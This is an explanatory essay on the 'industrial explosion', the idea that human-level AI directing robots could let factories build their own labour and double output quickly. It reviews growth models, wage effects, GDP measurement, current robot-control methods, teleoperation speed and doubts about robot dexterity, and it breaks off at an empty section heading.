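# The Industrial Explosion: Could Human-Level AI and Robots Build a Self-Growing Industrial Base?

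## What is an industrial explosion?

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period in which physical production doubles repeatedly and quickly, starting once machines can do all the work of making more machines. Industry today produces steel, lorries and machine tools, but not workers, so a firm that doubles its factories has to find people to run them. Human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, would remove this limit if it could also direct machines through manual work. Industry could then produce its own labour, and its growth would depend on how quickly it could copy itself. Some researchers calculate that it could do so about once a year with today's production methods. Others expect far slower growth, for reasons ranging from clumsy robots to politics.

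### Factories that jointly make their own machines

Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) describes a short supply chain. Making steel takes iron ore, coal and electricity. Making machinery takes steel, electronics and plastics. Building a factory takes concrete, steel and machinery. Traced a little further, the chain forms a loop in which every machine is made by another plant in the loop. For example, the mine that supplies the ore needs excavators, which come from a machinery plant that needs steel.

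The loop reproduces as a whole. For this reason, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, warns against the shorthand "self-replicating robots". A humanoid robot could not build another humanoid by itself, just as one worker could not make a car from ore. Davidson and Hadshar picture a set of factories that make parts for each other's machines and can together produce everything in the set. Most of those machines would not look like people. In this context, a robot is any machine that does physical work under AI direction, including excavators and self-driving lorries as well as humanoids.

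The world economy already contains such a loop, since it makes all the machines it uses, but it cannot produce on demand the people who run them. Three conditions would have to hold for the loop to grow without needing more people. Human-level AI would have to take over the designing, scheduling and supervising, robots would have to take over the manual work, and the machines' owners would have to reinvest much of the output in more machines. Without capable robots, expansion would still depend on the supply of manual workers, and even with capable AI and robots, the economy would be rich but hardly grow if owners reinvested little.

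Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that the loop runs on work such as construction, machining and assembly, so AI does not need to do every job. Whether it can replace lawyers or babysitters does not affect how fast the loop can grow. Binder measures growth in physical output and does not convert it into gross domestic product (GDP), because machines that make machines would lower the prices of goods so much that a total in dollars would mean little.

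### The arithmetic of doubling

Economists call the machines, buildings and infrastructure used in production, net of wear, the capital stock. Depreciation is the part of that stock that wears out or falls out of use each year. The stock grows when new capital outruns depreciation, so a bare-bones version of the growth rate is

g = s × a − d

where a is the amount of new capital that one unit of existing capital can make in a year, s is the savings rate (the share of output that owners reinvest) and d is the rate of depreciation.

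In an invented example, a capital stock worth 100 can make new capital worth 80 in a year, while 8 wears out. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock grows 72% a year. If they reinvest half, it grows 32%. If they reinvest a tenth, the new capital only replaces what wears out, and the stock doesn't grow. Today's rich economies are close to that last case. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, by Binder's account, and most of the remaining investment replaces worn-out capital. There is little reason to invest more as long as extra factories would stand empty for lack of workers.

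A continuous growth rate g gives a doubling time of 0.693/g years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. At the 72% in the invented example, it doubles in just under one year. (Doubling every year corresponds to a continuous rate of 69%, usually reported as 100% annual growth.) Over a decade, 3% growth raises output by about a third, while yearly doubling multiplies it by 1,024. If production methods stayed the same, demand for ore and energy would also grow 1,024-fold, so the formula should not be read as a forecast of indefinite growth.

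### Where the idea came from

The mathematician John von Neumann made the first serious attempt to work out how a machine could reproduce. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes an objection he had to answer. A machine that copies itself seems to need a description of itself. Since that description is part of the machine, it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann imagined a machine with a memory tape, afloat in a "sea" of spare parts. The machine follows the instructions on the tape, picking up parts, testing them, throwing back the wrong ones and joining the right ones. When the body of the offspring is complete, the machine copies its tape onto the offspring's blank one. It can do this without having to interpret the tape, so the tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself.

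The weakness is that someone has already supplied the sea of parts. If those parts are elaborate enough, reproduction becomes trivial. For example, a robot could "reproduce" just by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot.

The NASA volume came out of a 1980 summer study. In the chapter on replication, the team tried to design a factory that would not rely on a supply of ready-made parts. They sketched a "seed" factory for the Moon weighing 100 tons, about the payload of four Apollo missions, with mining and paving robots, chemical processing, parts fabrication, assembly, a central computer and a roof of solar cells. Working from lunar soil, it would make its own mass in machinery each working year. The team assumed the one-year figure at the start, then checked it for rough consistency. Their component estimates for a seed with that output totaled between 63 and 146 tons, and they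 called the numbers crude.

If each unit spends a year building one copy, one unit becomes 1,024 after ten doublings. NASA also calculated a faster case, in which finished units immediately help build the next one. Each unit is as productive as before, but the total multiplies by about 2.7 a year instead of 2. After ten working years, there are 12,367 units, compared with 512 in the slower case. The whole difference comes from how soon new capital starts to work, which is why construction lags matter in every later calculation.

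The chapter's most useful contribution was the concept of closure, meaning a system's ability to make everything it consists of. NASA's team divided closure into matter, energy and information. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had put achievable closure in matter at 90–96%. The remainder, nicknamed "vitamin parts" by engineers, included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Even a small missing share is a bigger problem than it looks, because a factory that grows a thousandfold needs a thousand times as many vitamin parts. An automated economy on Earth would start from a much better position than a lunar seed, since world industry already makes its own bearings and chips. It would still matter whether a particular country or firm could make them, and whether AI and robots could supply what people now contribute. Self-replication does not require full automation,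 however. The NASA team noted that people could live in the factory and help it reproduce, and that "manned machine economies can also self-replicate".

Robin Hanson brought the subject from engineering into economics in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), which adds machines that can replace workers to a standard growth model. With parameters he considered conservative, world output grows 4.3% a year before such machines become worth buying and 45% a year afterwards, which is a doubling every 18 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* cites this as being in line with Binder's own estimate, but the match gives that estimate less support than it appears to, because the two results rest on different mechanisms. Hanson assumed that doubling every input less than doubles output and that computer prices halve every two years. The falling prices supply nearly all of the speed.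 If prices stay constant in his formula, growth with intelligent machines drops back to about 4.3%. Binder holds technology fixed and gets fast growth from machines making machines.

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, brought the argument to a wider audience in two long interviews, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 and a year later in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He described two ways AI could speed up growth. Cheap cognitive labour would speed up invention, and removing the human bottleneck would let industry add factories, robots and machines together. To show that physics permits fast copying, he cited duckweed, which doubles in a couple of days on sunlight. Duckweed is weak evidence about an economy of steel and silicon, and for that Shulman turned to the costs of chips, robots and solar panels.

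In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published Davidson and Hadshar's note and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which treats industrial growth as one consequence of rapid AI progress. Binder, a physicist by training who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, followed in 2026 with calculations based on official US accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The contributors to this small literature know each other's work well. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting one of their two methods, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be. Davidson and Hadshar also call their work a "rough research note" and express limited confidence in it.

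### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three schematic stages.

In the stage of *AI-directed human labour*, people still do the manual work and AI tells them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could correct their technique in real time, reorganise the plant around what it observes and coordinate crews across a large project. *The Industrial Explosion* places this stage first because it needs progress only in cognitive AI, and estimates that it could raise physical output about tenfold: a factor of 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run firms and 2 from office workers who move into manual jobs. The estimate looks generous. It multiplies the factors as though they were independent, and it attributes the gap between average and top firms to management, when some of it surely reflects better equipment or easier products. Ten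 times the output would also need far more materials and machinery than factories now receive. Whatever the right figure, the gain happens only once, because people can only work so efficiently. After that, growth again depends on adding more workers.

The next stage is *autonomous robot factories*, when the industrial explosion proper begins. Robots gradually take over physical tasks, and people keep the ones where their advantage is greatest until robots surpass them there too. Humanoids may be common at first because most existing equipment is built for human bodies, but later designs could take other forms. Once no step needs a person, factories can use their output to build more capacity for as long as materials and energy last.

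The last stage is *nanotechnology*, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. The argument for it is that small things are quicker to build, just as bacteria multiply faster than large animals. This is by far the most speculative stage, and the case for a yearly doubling does not depend on it.

### How it differs from an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to start later and to run more slowly at first.

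They expect the industrial explosion to start later because cognitive tasks are easier to automate than physical ones. The tasks that matter for AI research are less varied than those of physical industry. Office work leaves documents and screen recordings to learn from, whereas data on physical work is expensive to gather. Slipping, jamming and breakage also make physical tasks harder, but don't affect software.

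One reason for the slower pace is that robot technology improves more slowly than AI. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that computation per dollar doubles about every two years and algorithmic efficiency every year or less, which together halve the cost of running AI roughly every eight months. For robot technology, they suggest that efficiency doubles every one to four years. That figure is a judgement, and they admit they lack trustworthy data on how robot costs fall as production rises. Their argument from time lags seems stronger. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system soon after training it, but would need years to manufacture its first million humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

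The two processes can reinforce each other. AI researchers could design better robots, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that an expanding industrial base would supply the power stations and chips for more AI. But neither process strictly requires the other. Binder assumes no new technology and no self-improving AI. In his account, human-level AI with robots to direct is enough for an industrial explosion.

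### The main doubts

Robot control may lag well behind cognitive AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in early 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. Inputs may also run scarce. Binder concedes that oil would run short, and readers who commented on his series thought advanced chips were a more likely constraint. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links, meaning essential tasks that stay slow or scarce, would restrain the explosion. Governments may also decide against it, although Shulman doubts that they could hold back for long while rivals went ahead.

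## Why would labour that can be manufactured change economic growth?

In the standard model of economic growth, output depends on capital and labour. A common version is

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is yearly output, K is the capital stock, L is labour and α is capital's share of income. (A technology term would multiply the right-hand side, but it stays constant in the examples below.) If capital and labour both double, output doubles, because a second set of factories with a second set of workers can make everything again. Economists call this constant returns to scale. If only capital doubles, output rises by less. With α at 0.4, doubling the machines raises output by 32%. Doubling them again adds another 32%, but takes twice as many new machines.

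Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, illustrates the problem with laptops. The first ones make workers more productive, but if a country keeps producing them, eventually nobody will be left to use the next one.

Suppose that capital is worth two years of output, that people save half of output, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. Savings add capital worth a quarter of the existing stock, so at first the stock grows 20% a year after wear. If labour is fixed and α is 0.4, output initially grows 0.4 × 20% = 8% a year. But capital grows faster than output, so each year's savings are smaller relative to the stock being maintained. Output growth falls to 2.9% after ten years and 1.6% after twenty, and output levels off at just under three times its initial level.

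### When machines supply the labour

Now suppose that machines can do all the work, so that adding capital also adds labour. Output becomes proportional to capital:

Y = A × K

Economists call this an AK model, where A is yearly output per unit of capital (0.5 in the example). Capital still grows 20% a year, but output now grows at the same rate, and the rate doesn't fall. Output doubles about every 3.5 years. After twenty years it is 55 times its starting level, whereas with fixed labour it would only have doubled.

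The example assumes that capital, including the robots, is still worth two years of output. If the robots were expensive enough to raise that to four years, growth would be 7.5%, and at ten years it would be zero. Manufacturing labour removes the reason for growth to fade, but the growth rate still depends on what that labour costs.

The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) adds human workers back in, so that Y = AK + BL. People keep producing, but their share of total output keeps shrinking. The review also shows that robots don't need to improve for this to happen. As ordinary equipment accumulates and technology advances, wages rise, and eventually a robot of fixed price becomes cheaper than a worker, though the review doesn't estimate when.

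In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated how cheap an AI worker would have to be for the economy to grow more than 30% a year in the constant-returns case. They held technology constant and used the size of the US workforce and capital stock. The threshold is $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the savings rate, which gives about $15,000 for a savings rate of 20%, in line with Western history. They estimated that an AI worker would actually cost roughly that much if software could match the efficiency of the human brain. Delays of a few years between investing and getting the new workers reduced growth only slightly.

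However, their $15,000 figure covers computation but not a robot body, so it fits accounting better than welding. In their model, growth is inversely proportional to the worker's cost raised to the power of 0.7. If a body raised the total cost to $60,000, growth would drop from 30% to about 11%, which is still several times today's rate but no longer explosive by their definition.

Hanson's much earlier model, which relies on ever cheaper computers, has weaker returns, so doubling labour, computers and other capital together raises output by only 71%. When Hanson reserved a fifth of labour's contribution for people, perhaps because customers value being served by a human, the economy doubled every 27 months instead of every 18. His assumptions that capital never wears out and that new machines are ready instantly both raise growth.

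### Automating production and automating research

So far, technology has either stood still or improved at a rate set outside the model. Another strand of growth theory tries to explain where the improvements come from. Unlike a machine, an idea can be used in any number of factories at once. Doubling the factories and workers therefore doubles output even without new ideas, and if the larger workforce also finds better ideas, output more than doubles. This is called increasing returns to scale, and it can make the growth rate itself rise.

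Davidson uses this mechanism to explain economic growth over the past 10,000 years. For most of that time, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. World growth rose from 0.03% a year to 0.3% over thousands of years, then to 3% over a few hundred. Then, from about 1880, people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they got richer. More output no longer led to more people, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. With AI workers, an economy could again turn output into more labour.

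The historical evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that five regions that had developed in isolation ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE, but five regions is a small sample. A model of this kind fitted by Davidson's colleague David Roodman also failed to predict how fast growth would be around the Industrial Revolution, which suggests that something besides population changed. Davidson thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that cheap robots able to do any job would produce growth above 30% a year.

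Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, but a growing AI workforce could make up for this. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that US technology has advanced about a third (0.32) as fast as research effort has grown. If AI automates both production and research, growth accelerates whenever this figure and the exponent on capital add up to more than 1. The exponent therefore has to exceed 0.68, which is well below the 1 needed for constant returns in production. Erdil and Besiroglu consider widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century about as likely as not.

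The effect on growth depends on which of the two activities AI takes over. If machines take over production and technology does not improve, Trammell and Korinek get fast, steady growth, as in the AK example. If the machines also improve at a steady rate, growth speeds up.

Automating research alone raises growth less in the long run, because factories still need people. Under Bloom's estimate, it raises the long-run rate of technological progress only from a third of the population growth rate to a half. Growth could surge temporarily first, and by a large amount. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as the world has human ones. Growth could also take off for longer if research is unusually productive in the areas that matter, as it has been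 in computer chips, whose efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the workforce improving it. But growth could be slower if experiments have to run one after another, or if firms won't pay for inventions that a rival will supersede within months.

If AI automates both production and research, output in the standard research model reaches infinity in finite time. No economy does that, and Davidson treats the result as a sign that the model stops applying at some point, though it may still be informative before then. An industrial explosion needs only automated production and roughly constant returns, and can happen even if technology doesn't improve.

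There is little sign of this in economic data yet. Trammell and Korinek report that capital and labour still complement each other and that growth is not rising. One of them also examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, using data up to 2025, and found little evidence of a takeoff.

### What happens to wages

Under full automation, labour's share of income falls towards zero in nearly all the cases Trammell and Korinek consider. Wages may still rise, because a tiny share of an enormous output can be worth more than a large share of today's output.

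The effect of robots on wages depends on how closely they resemble workers. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have exactly the same skills as locals, wages end up unchanged once there are enough factories for everyone. If their skills differ even slightly, locals can specialise in what they do relatively well, and locals' total wages rise. With robots, those wages rise fast because machines become so plentiful.

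This result assumes that nothing else is scarce. If people and robots share a fixed amount of land and natural resources, more robots make each additional worker, human or machine, less useful. If robots are perfect substitutes for people and technology improves only the robots, wages fall towards zero. If they are imperfect substitutes, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers switch between people and robots when their relative costs change. If land and resources earn 5% of income, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that wages fall only when the elasticity is above 20, which is close to perfect substitution. In this version, even a modest human speciality would therefore protect wages.

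Technical progress can also hurt workers if it favours robots. Suppose robots make some goods alone and people using equipment make others. When robots improve, owners move capital from the workers' equipment into robots, which makes the workers less productive. If equipment accounts for a third of income in the sector that employs people, wages rise only when technology for workers improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

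Current evidence doesn't settle what would happen to wages at the end of this process. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses a constant-returns model and data from twelve industrialised countries to estimate that more automation would raise average wages from current levels, though it could reduce them in some sectors. Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh, in work that the review cites, also find that wages rise at first, but then fall as the last tasks are automated, and stay low afterwards. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives an endpoint at which people earn what it would cost to do the same work with computers, which could be very little if computing keeps getting cheaper. In Hanson's model, wages fall as fast as computer prices, possibly below what a person needs to live on, although people who own a constant fraction of the capital get richer.

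Trammell and Korinek describe one case in which fast growth leaves labour's share of income intact. Machines take over making machines, while people remain important in producing consumer goods and services. With the numbers from the worked example, capital grows 20% a year, consumption grows 8% a year without slowing, and workers keep 60% of the income from consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek set this aside as an edge case because the elasticity of substitution in consumer goods has to be exactly 1. If it were lower, scarce human labour would hold consumption back. The case is still relevant here because Binder's loop of factories needs work such as machining and building, but not personal services such as babysitting.

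### Physical output and GDP

In that last case, the stock of machinery doubles every 3.5 years and consumption every 8.7, so no single growth rate describes the economy well. Collapsing prices add to the problem because statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth rates of different goods, weighted by spending on each. If manufactured goods account for 20% of spending and their output doubles in a year, while output of everything else grows 2%, GDP grows about 22%. If manufactured goods then become so cheap that they account for only 2% of spending, the same doubling yields GDP growth of about 4%.

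In an interview with the research organisation Epoch AI, Philip Trammell explained why this might happen repeatedly. A new product starts with a small share of spending because it is expensive. Its share grows as the price falls and people buy much more of it, then shrinks once they have enough, as happened with food. The goods that dominate GDP are therefore always ones that are still fairly hard to make. Trammell thinks this could keep measured growth modest for a while after full automation, even as the world changed remarkably, but he doubts it could do so indefinitely. He considers growth ten times today's rate more likely than not within five decades.

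The argument works better for consumer goods than for machines. GDP includes investment, so if owners keep spending half their income on machines, and production of those machines grows 20% a year, that alone adds ten percentage points to GDP growth. An industrial explosion with heavy reinvestment would therefore probably show up in GDP, but GDP would still be a poor measure of tonnes of steel or numbers of robots. The 30% growth threshold used by Davidson, and by Erdil and Besiroglu, is also a different test from a yearly doubling of physical production.

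### Does the result rest on a knife-edge?

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, replies to Davidson and to Erdil and Besiroglu. It notes that an AK model is extremely sensitive to the exponent on capital. If the exponent is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate forever. If it is slightly lower, growth eventually dies out, and if it is slightly higher, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite. There is no obvious reason for the exponent in a real economy to be exactly 1, and the essay treats explosive growth as an assumption of the models rather than a finding.

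This is a good objection to forecasts of endless growth, but it isn't specific to explosive growth. Davidson noted that most models of ordinary steady growth have the same defect. An industrial explosion also doesn't need to last forever. Five doublings would multiply output by 32, which would be momentous even if growth stopped there, and would only require roughly constant returns for a limited time. The table shows how far returns can depart from constant by changing only the exponent in the worked example (half of output saved, 5% wear, capital initially worth two years of output, no technological progress).

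| Exponent on capital | Growth at the start | Years to 8 times the output | Years to 32 times | Output levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10 | 17 | no limit |
| 0.95 | 19% | 12 | 21 | 19 trillion times the start |
| 0.9 | 18% | 13 | 25 | 2 million times |
| 0.7 | 14% | 30 | 128 | 43 times |
| 0.4 (fixed labour) | 8% | never | never | 2.9 times |

With an exponent of 0.9, just below the knife-edge, growth does die out, but only long after physical limits would have stopped it. The first five doublings take 25 years instead of 17. At 0.7, output takes 30 years to grow eightfold and more than a century to reach 32 times its starting level, so the reply holds only if the exponent is close to 1.

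Technological progress strengthens the reply. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones) gives the long-run growth rate of output per worker in the standard model as g/(1 − α), where g is the rate of technological progress and α is capital's share of income. If g is 1% and capital's share is a third, output per worker grows 1.5% a year. Trammell and Korinek apply the same multiplier to a fully automated economy in which land and resources receive 5% of income and capital receives the other 95%. There, 1% technological progress supports 20% growth.

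The Foundation for American Innovation essay has another argument for sharply diminishing returns. Qatar has access to a nearly unlimited supply of migrant workers, yet an additional worker there produces very little, so an unlimited AI workforce would soon be worth little too. This seems to miss the point of the AK model, in which factories multiply along with the workers. The essay's argument about demand is better. A pizzeria that keeps getting more productive will run out of people who want pizza, and if capital owners spend all their income on more capital, they may end up with the equivalent of China's empty cities. High returns would give owners a reason to keep saving, but only as long as somebody wants what the new factories make. The essay expects AI to bring a temporary and possibly dramatic speed-up, which is compatible with several fast doublings, but its author finds sustained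 GDP growth of 30% hard to imagine.

The more serious uncertainty is the 0.95 exponent itself. Trammell and Korinek base it on the share of income that goes to natural resources today, which is below 5% and not noticeably rising. They note that energy and other resources are hard to replace with other inputs in the short run but easier to replace over longer periods. The 5% share comes from an economy that doubles every couple of decades and has time to find replacements. An economy that doubled every year or two would have much less time, so its returns could fall well below what that share suggests.

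## Could human-level AI control robots well enough for skilled manual work?

Growth models treat a robot as a worker that factories can build. This assumes that AI can control robots well enough to do jobs such as repairing a leaking pump. A mechanic uses perception to find the leak, and may have to listen to a bearing or feel for play in the shaft as well as look. The mechanic then has to plan the order of the work, which is to shut the valves, drain the casing, remove the coupling and replace the seal. Loosening a rusted bolt without snapping it and pressing the new seal in straight both take force control. If the bolt snaps anyway, error recovery means noticing the break and drilling the bolt out. A mechanic who learns on the job will also know which bolt sticks on the next pump of that make.

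Fitting a wiring harness, the branching bundle of cables in a car, needs the same abilities in different proportions. The work involves little diagnosis, but the cables lie differently each time, and the fitter may have to push connectors into place by feel where the space is too cramped to see into.

Planning and learning on the job are mostly cognitive, so human-level AI should be good at them. Force control also depends on motors, grippers and touch sensors. Error recovery needs both good AI and good hardware, since even a capable AI can't correct a slip that its sensors don't detect.

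### How current robots work

The dominant approach to general-purpose robot control is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Physical Intelligence, which develops AI for other firms' robots.

A planning model breaks a task such as cleaning the kitchen into steps like opening the fridge door. An image model generates a picture of what the cameras should see a few seconds later, perhaps with the gripper around the handle. It makes a new picture when the step changes or after four seconds. The main model combines the instruction, the picture and the live camera images, and a small, fast part of it outputs the next 50 movements, which cover one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these before switching to a newly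 computed batch. A simple motor controller drives the joints to each target position.

This arrangement addresses much of the worry that large models are too slow for physical work. The slow parts run in the background, and the company trained the model to tolerate delays of up to 240 milliseconds. But for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds at a time, the robot doesn't react to new camera images. A dropped bolt falls 44 centimetres in 0.3 seconds. To catch a slip as it begins, the robot would need a faster control loop, probably one that uses touch.

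The model learns mainly by imitating recordings of operators steering the robot's arms through a task many times, a technique known as teleoperation. Developers often discard the clumsy recordings. Ai and colleagues kept them, along with the robots' own failed attempts, and labelled each recording with its speed, its mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. When the robot is used, its instructions specify a fast performance of quality 5 with no mistakes. In a test on folding T-shirts and shorts, adding poorer recordings kept improving the model trained with labels, but could make the model trained without them worse.

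Robots trained by imitation often fail in the last millimetre of a task, such as when a plug has to enter its socket. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, also from Physical Intelligence, used practice to reduce these failures. They froze the large model and trained a small network to adjust its movements. A person marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second small network learned to predict which movements would lead to success. The robots practised driving screws, fastening zip ties and plugging in chargers and Ethernet cables. Success on a difficult screw insertion rose from 20% to 65%, which is still too low for a fitter's job, but the improvement took a few hours at most. The robots also completed the hardest phases of the tasks up to three times faster.

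### Running a robot as a remote job

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. People already fly drones, perform surgery and operate factory equipment remotely. An AI system given the same controls should be able to do so too, just as a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months.

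Binder doubts that AI will reach human level only in programming and paperwork, though one could define human-level AI that narrowly. He thinks that doing all remote cognitive work requires real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. This is the weakest step in the argument. Very little office work requires a response within a fraction of a second, so an AI system could be excellent at accounting and engineering and still be bad at operating a robot with a joystick.

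A stronger argument for the same conclusion is that the AI system wouldn't have to move the joints itself. It could leave that to a fast controller like those Physical Intelligence trains. Robotics engineers now build such controllers largely at computers, so AI that could do every remote job could do much of this work too. Binder adds that hand movements take only a second or two, so a fleet of arms or a simulator could practise them in vast numbers. Simulators would make this cheap, but a reader who replied to his post noted that their physics is still too inaccurate for many handling tasks. The same reader thought AI could help fix that well before it reached human level, because the work is mostly programming and physics.

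The best evidence for Binder's argument is that intelligent people can do skilled work with equipment much worse than a human hand. As Binder recounts, technicians have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and operators have built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles. Amputees farm, weld and work in construction with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers that the wearer opens and closes by pulling a cable.

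These cases are better evidence about hardware than about AI. The person at the controls has a lifetime of experience handling objects, which an AI system would have to get some other way. The hook's wearer can also feel some resistance through the cable. And underwater construction succeeds partly because the work was redesigned around fittings that machines can connect.

Ai and colleagues had recorded laundry folding only on small, light robot arms, and then tested their model on folding a shirt with a much larger and heavier pair. They gave the same task to ten of their most experienced operators, who had averaged 375 hours of teleoperation but had never folded a shirt with the larger arms. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%, though the operators got slightly further through the task on average. The model adapted to the new arms about as well as the experts did,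 but this was a single task, tested by the model's developer.

### How much slower is teleoperated work?

Direct comparisons suggest teleoperation takes roughly three or four times as long as working by hand. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people picked up a pen in 7 seconds by hand and in 31 seconds through the best of the interfaces tested, and succeeded every time with both. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) found a median of 37 seconds by hand and 111 seconds by remote control for a task with eye surgery instruments. The gap shrank by about 27 seconds with each trial, though the instrument tip still moved at only a quarter of its manual speed.

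Some of the delay comes from the controls. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), sixteen people used a robotic arm to collect rocks. Each rock took 48 seconds with a joystick and 18 seconds when the operator used gaze to direct a partly automated arm. Most of the time saved was in grasping. An AI controller doesn't need a joystick, so it could avoid much of this delay. On some of the tasks Xu and colleagues tested, the trained robot was faster than human teleoperators.

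The robot also causes part of the delay. In *Re-expression of manual expertise through semi-automatic control of a teleoperated system* (2024), people completed a skilled manual task about as often through a robot as by hand, but much more slowly. The paper concludes that the task needed a purpose-built arm because a conventional industrial one was too slow, a limit that better AI would not have removed.

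Slowness matters less for robots than for people because robots can work around the clock. At a quarter of human speed, a robot working all 168 hours of the week would get through slightly more than a person working 40. Downtime for charging and repairs would reduce that, and some jobs, such as stopping a leak, have to be done quickly. For most factory work, though, slowness would make robots more expensive to use but wouldn't rule them out.

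### Which jobs need hands

Binder also estimated how much of the work in a self-growing industrial economy needs dexterity. He took the occupations such an economy would need, split them into tasks using a US government database, and sorted the tasks by the abilities a machine would need to do them. More than half were either unnecessary or could be done by a remote worker. Another 6% were operating vehicles and machines, and 8% were inspecting or measuring things. The remaining 33% needed movement and manual dexterity.

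Half of this manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoors, and the other 18%, or about 6% of all the labour, is maintenance, repair and installation. Factory work looks the easiest to automate. Industrial arms are already stronger and more precise than people, but programming them costs several times as much as the arm, so firms use them only for repetitive jobs. An AI system that could work out the movements itself would remove most of that cost. Specialised machines can also drive screws, tape bundles and splice wires, with a person feeding in the parts.

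Most construction work is coarse and heavy, and machines already supply the force. Binder thinks engineers could design robots for the rest of the work, but he admits that he didn't go through the tasks one by one, so his optimism about building sites is only a judgement. His optimism about repair is also a judgement. He infers what humanoid robots could do from demonstrations of light housework, none of which involved digging or power tools.

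### Brooks on touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual jobs within decades. Brooks has worked on robots since the 1970s, and his companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots.

Developers hope that robots will learn dexterity from large numbers of recordings, as other systems learned to transcribe speech, label images and write. Brooks's main objection is that in each of those cases, engineers already had a good way of presenting the data. Speech systems, for example, used signal processing that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, which we can't yet record properly, store or play back. Tesla and Figure, which make humanoid robots, have said that they train them on video of people at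 work, but Brooks thinks such video leaves out much of what guides the hands.

The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she dropped matches and took four times as long.

She did succeed, which gives some support to Binder, who points out that people with numb fingertips can still lift a brimming glass without spilling it. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, and most robot grippers sense far less. The European physics laboratory CERN, which uses remote handling, is adding force feedback and touch sensors for its operators, according to Shadow Robot's *Teleoperations Robotics White Paper March 2025* (2025). Shadow Robot makes robot hands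 and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but CERN's choice suggests that experienced users miss the sense of touch.

Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. Most systems learn to choose each action from the current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Physical Intelligence's newer models partly address this by planning in steps and remembering earlier images, but they don't use touch to adjust the plan.

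More intelligence would help robots learn, but it would not by itself give them better hands. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry, and that the standard robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, much like those he used in the 1970s. All the arms that Ai and colleagues tested had such jaws. Touch depends on both hardware and learning, because engineers have to build the sensors and a controller then has to learn to interpret the signals.

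Brooks's safety warning is also about hardware. Full-sized walking robots keep their balance by driving stiff legs with powerful motors, and when they fall, the legs can hit someone hard. Doubling a robot's size multiplies the energy involved by at least eight. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away. This is a serious obstacle to using humanoids in homes and hospitals, but a smaller one in factories, where owners can fence robots off or put them on wheels, as Brooks's current company does.

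Brooks and Binder disagree less than they seem to. Brooks disputes the claim that one humanoid will do any manual job without changes to the workplace. When a reader mentioned a woman who lives independently without a sense of touch, he replied that her dexterity was far from what factory jobs demand, and that people without arms can't do such jobs unless someone restructures the work. Binder's economy can restructure jobs, for example by mounting a welding torch on a robot arm instead of teaching a robot hand to hold one. Brooks himself expects many robots of different shapes to be doing specialised work within fifteen years. Both also single out work that a person does by feel, without being able to see, as a hard case.

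### Tests in unfamiliar settings

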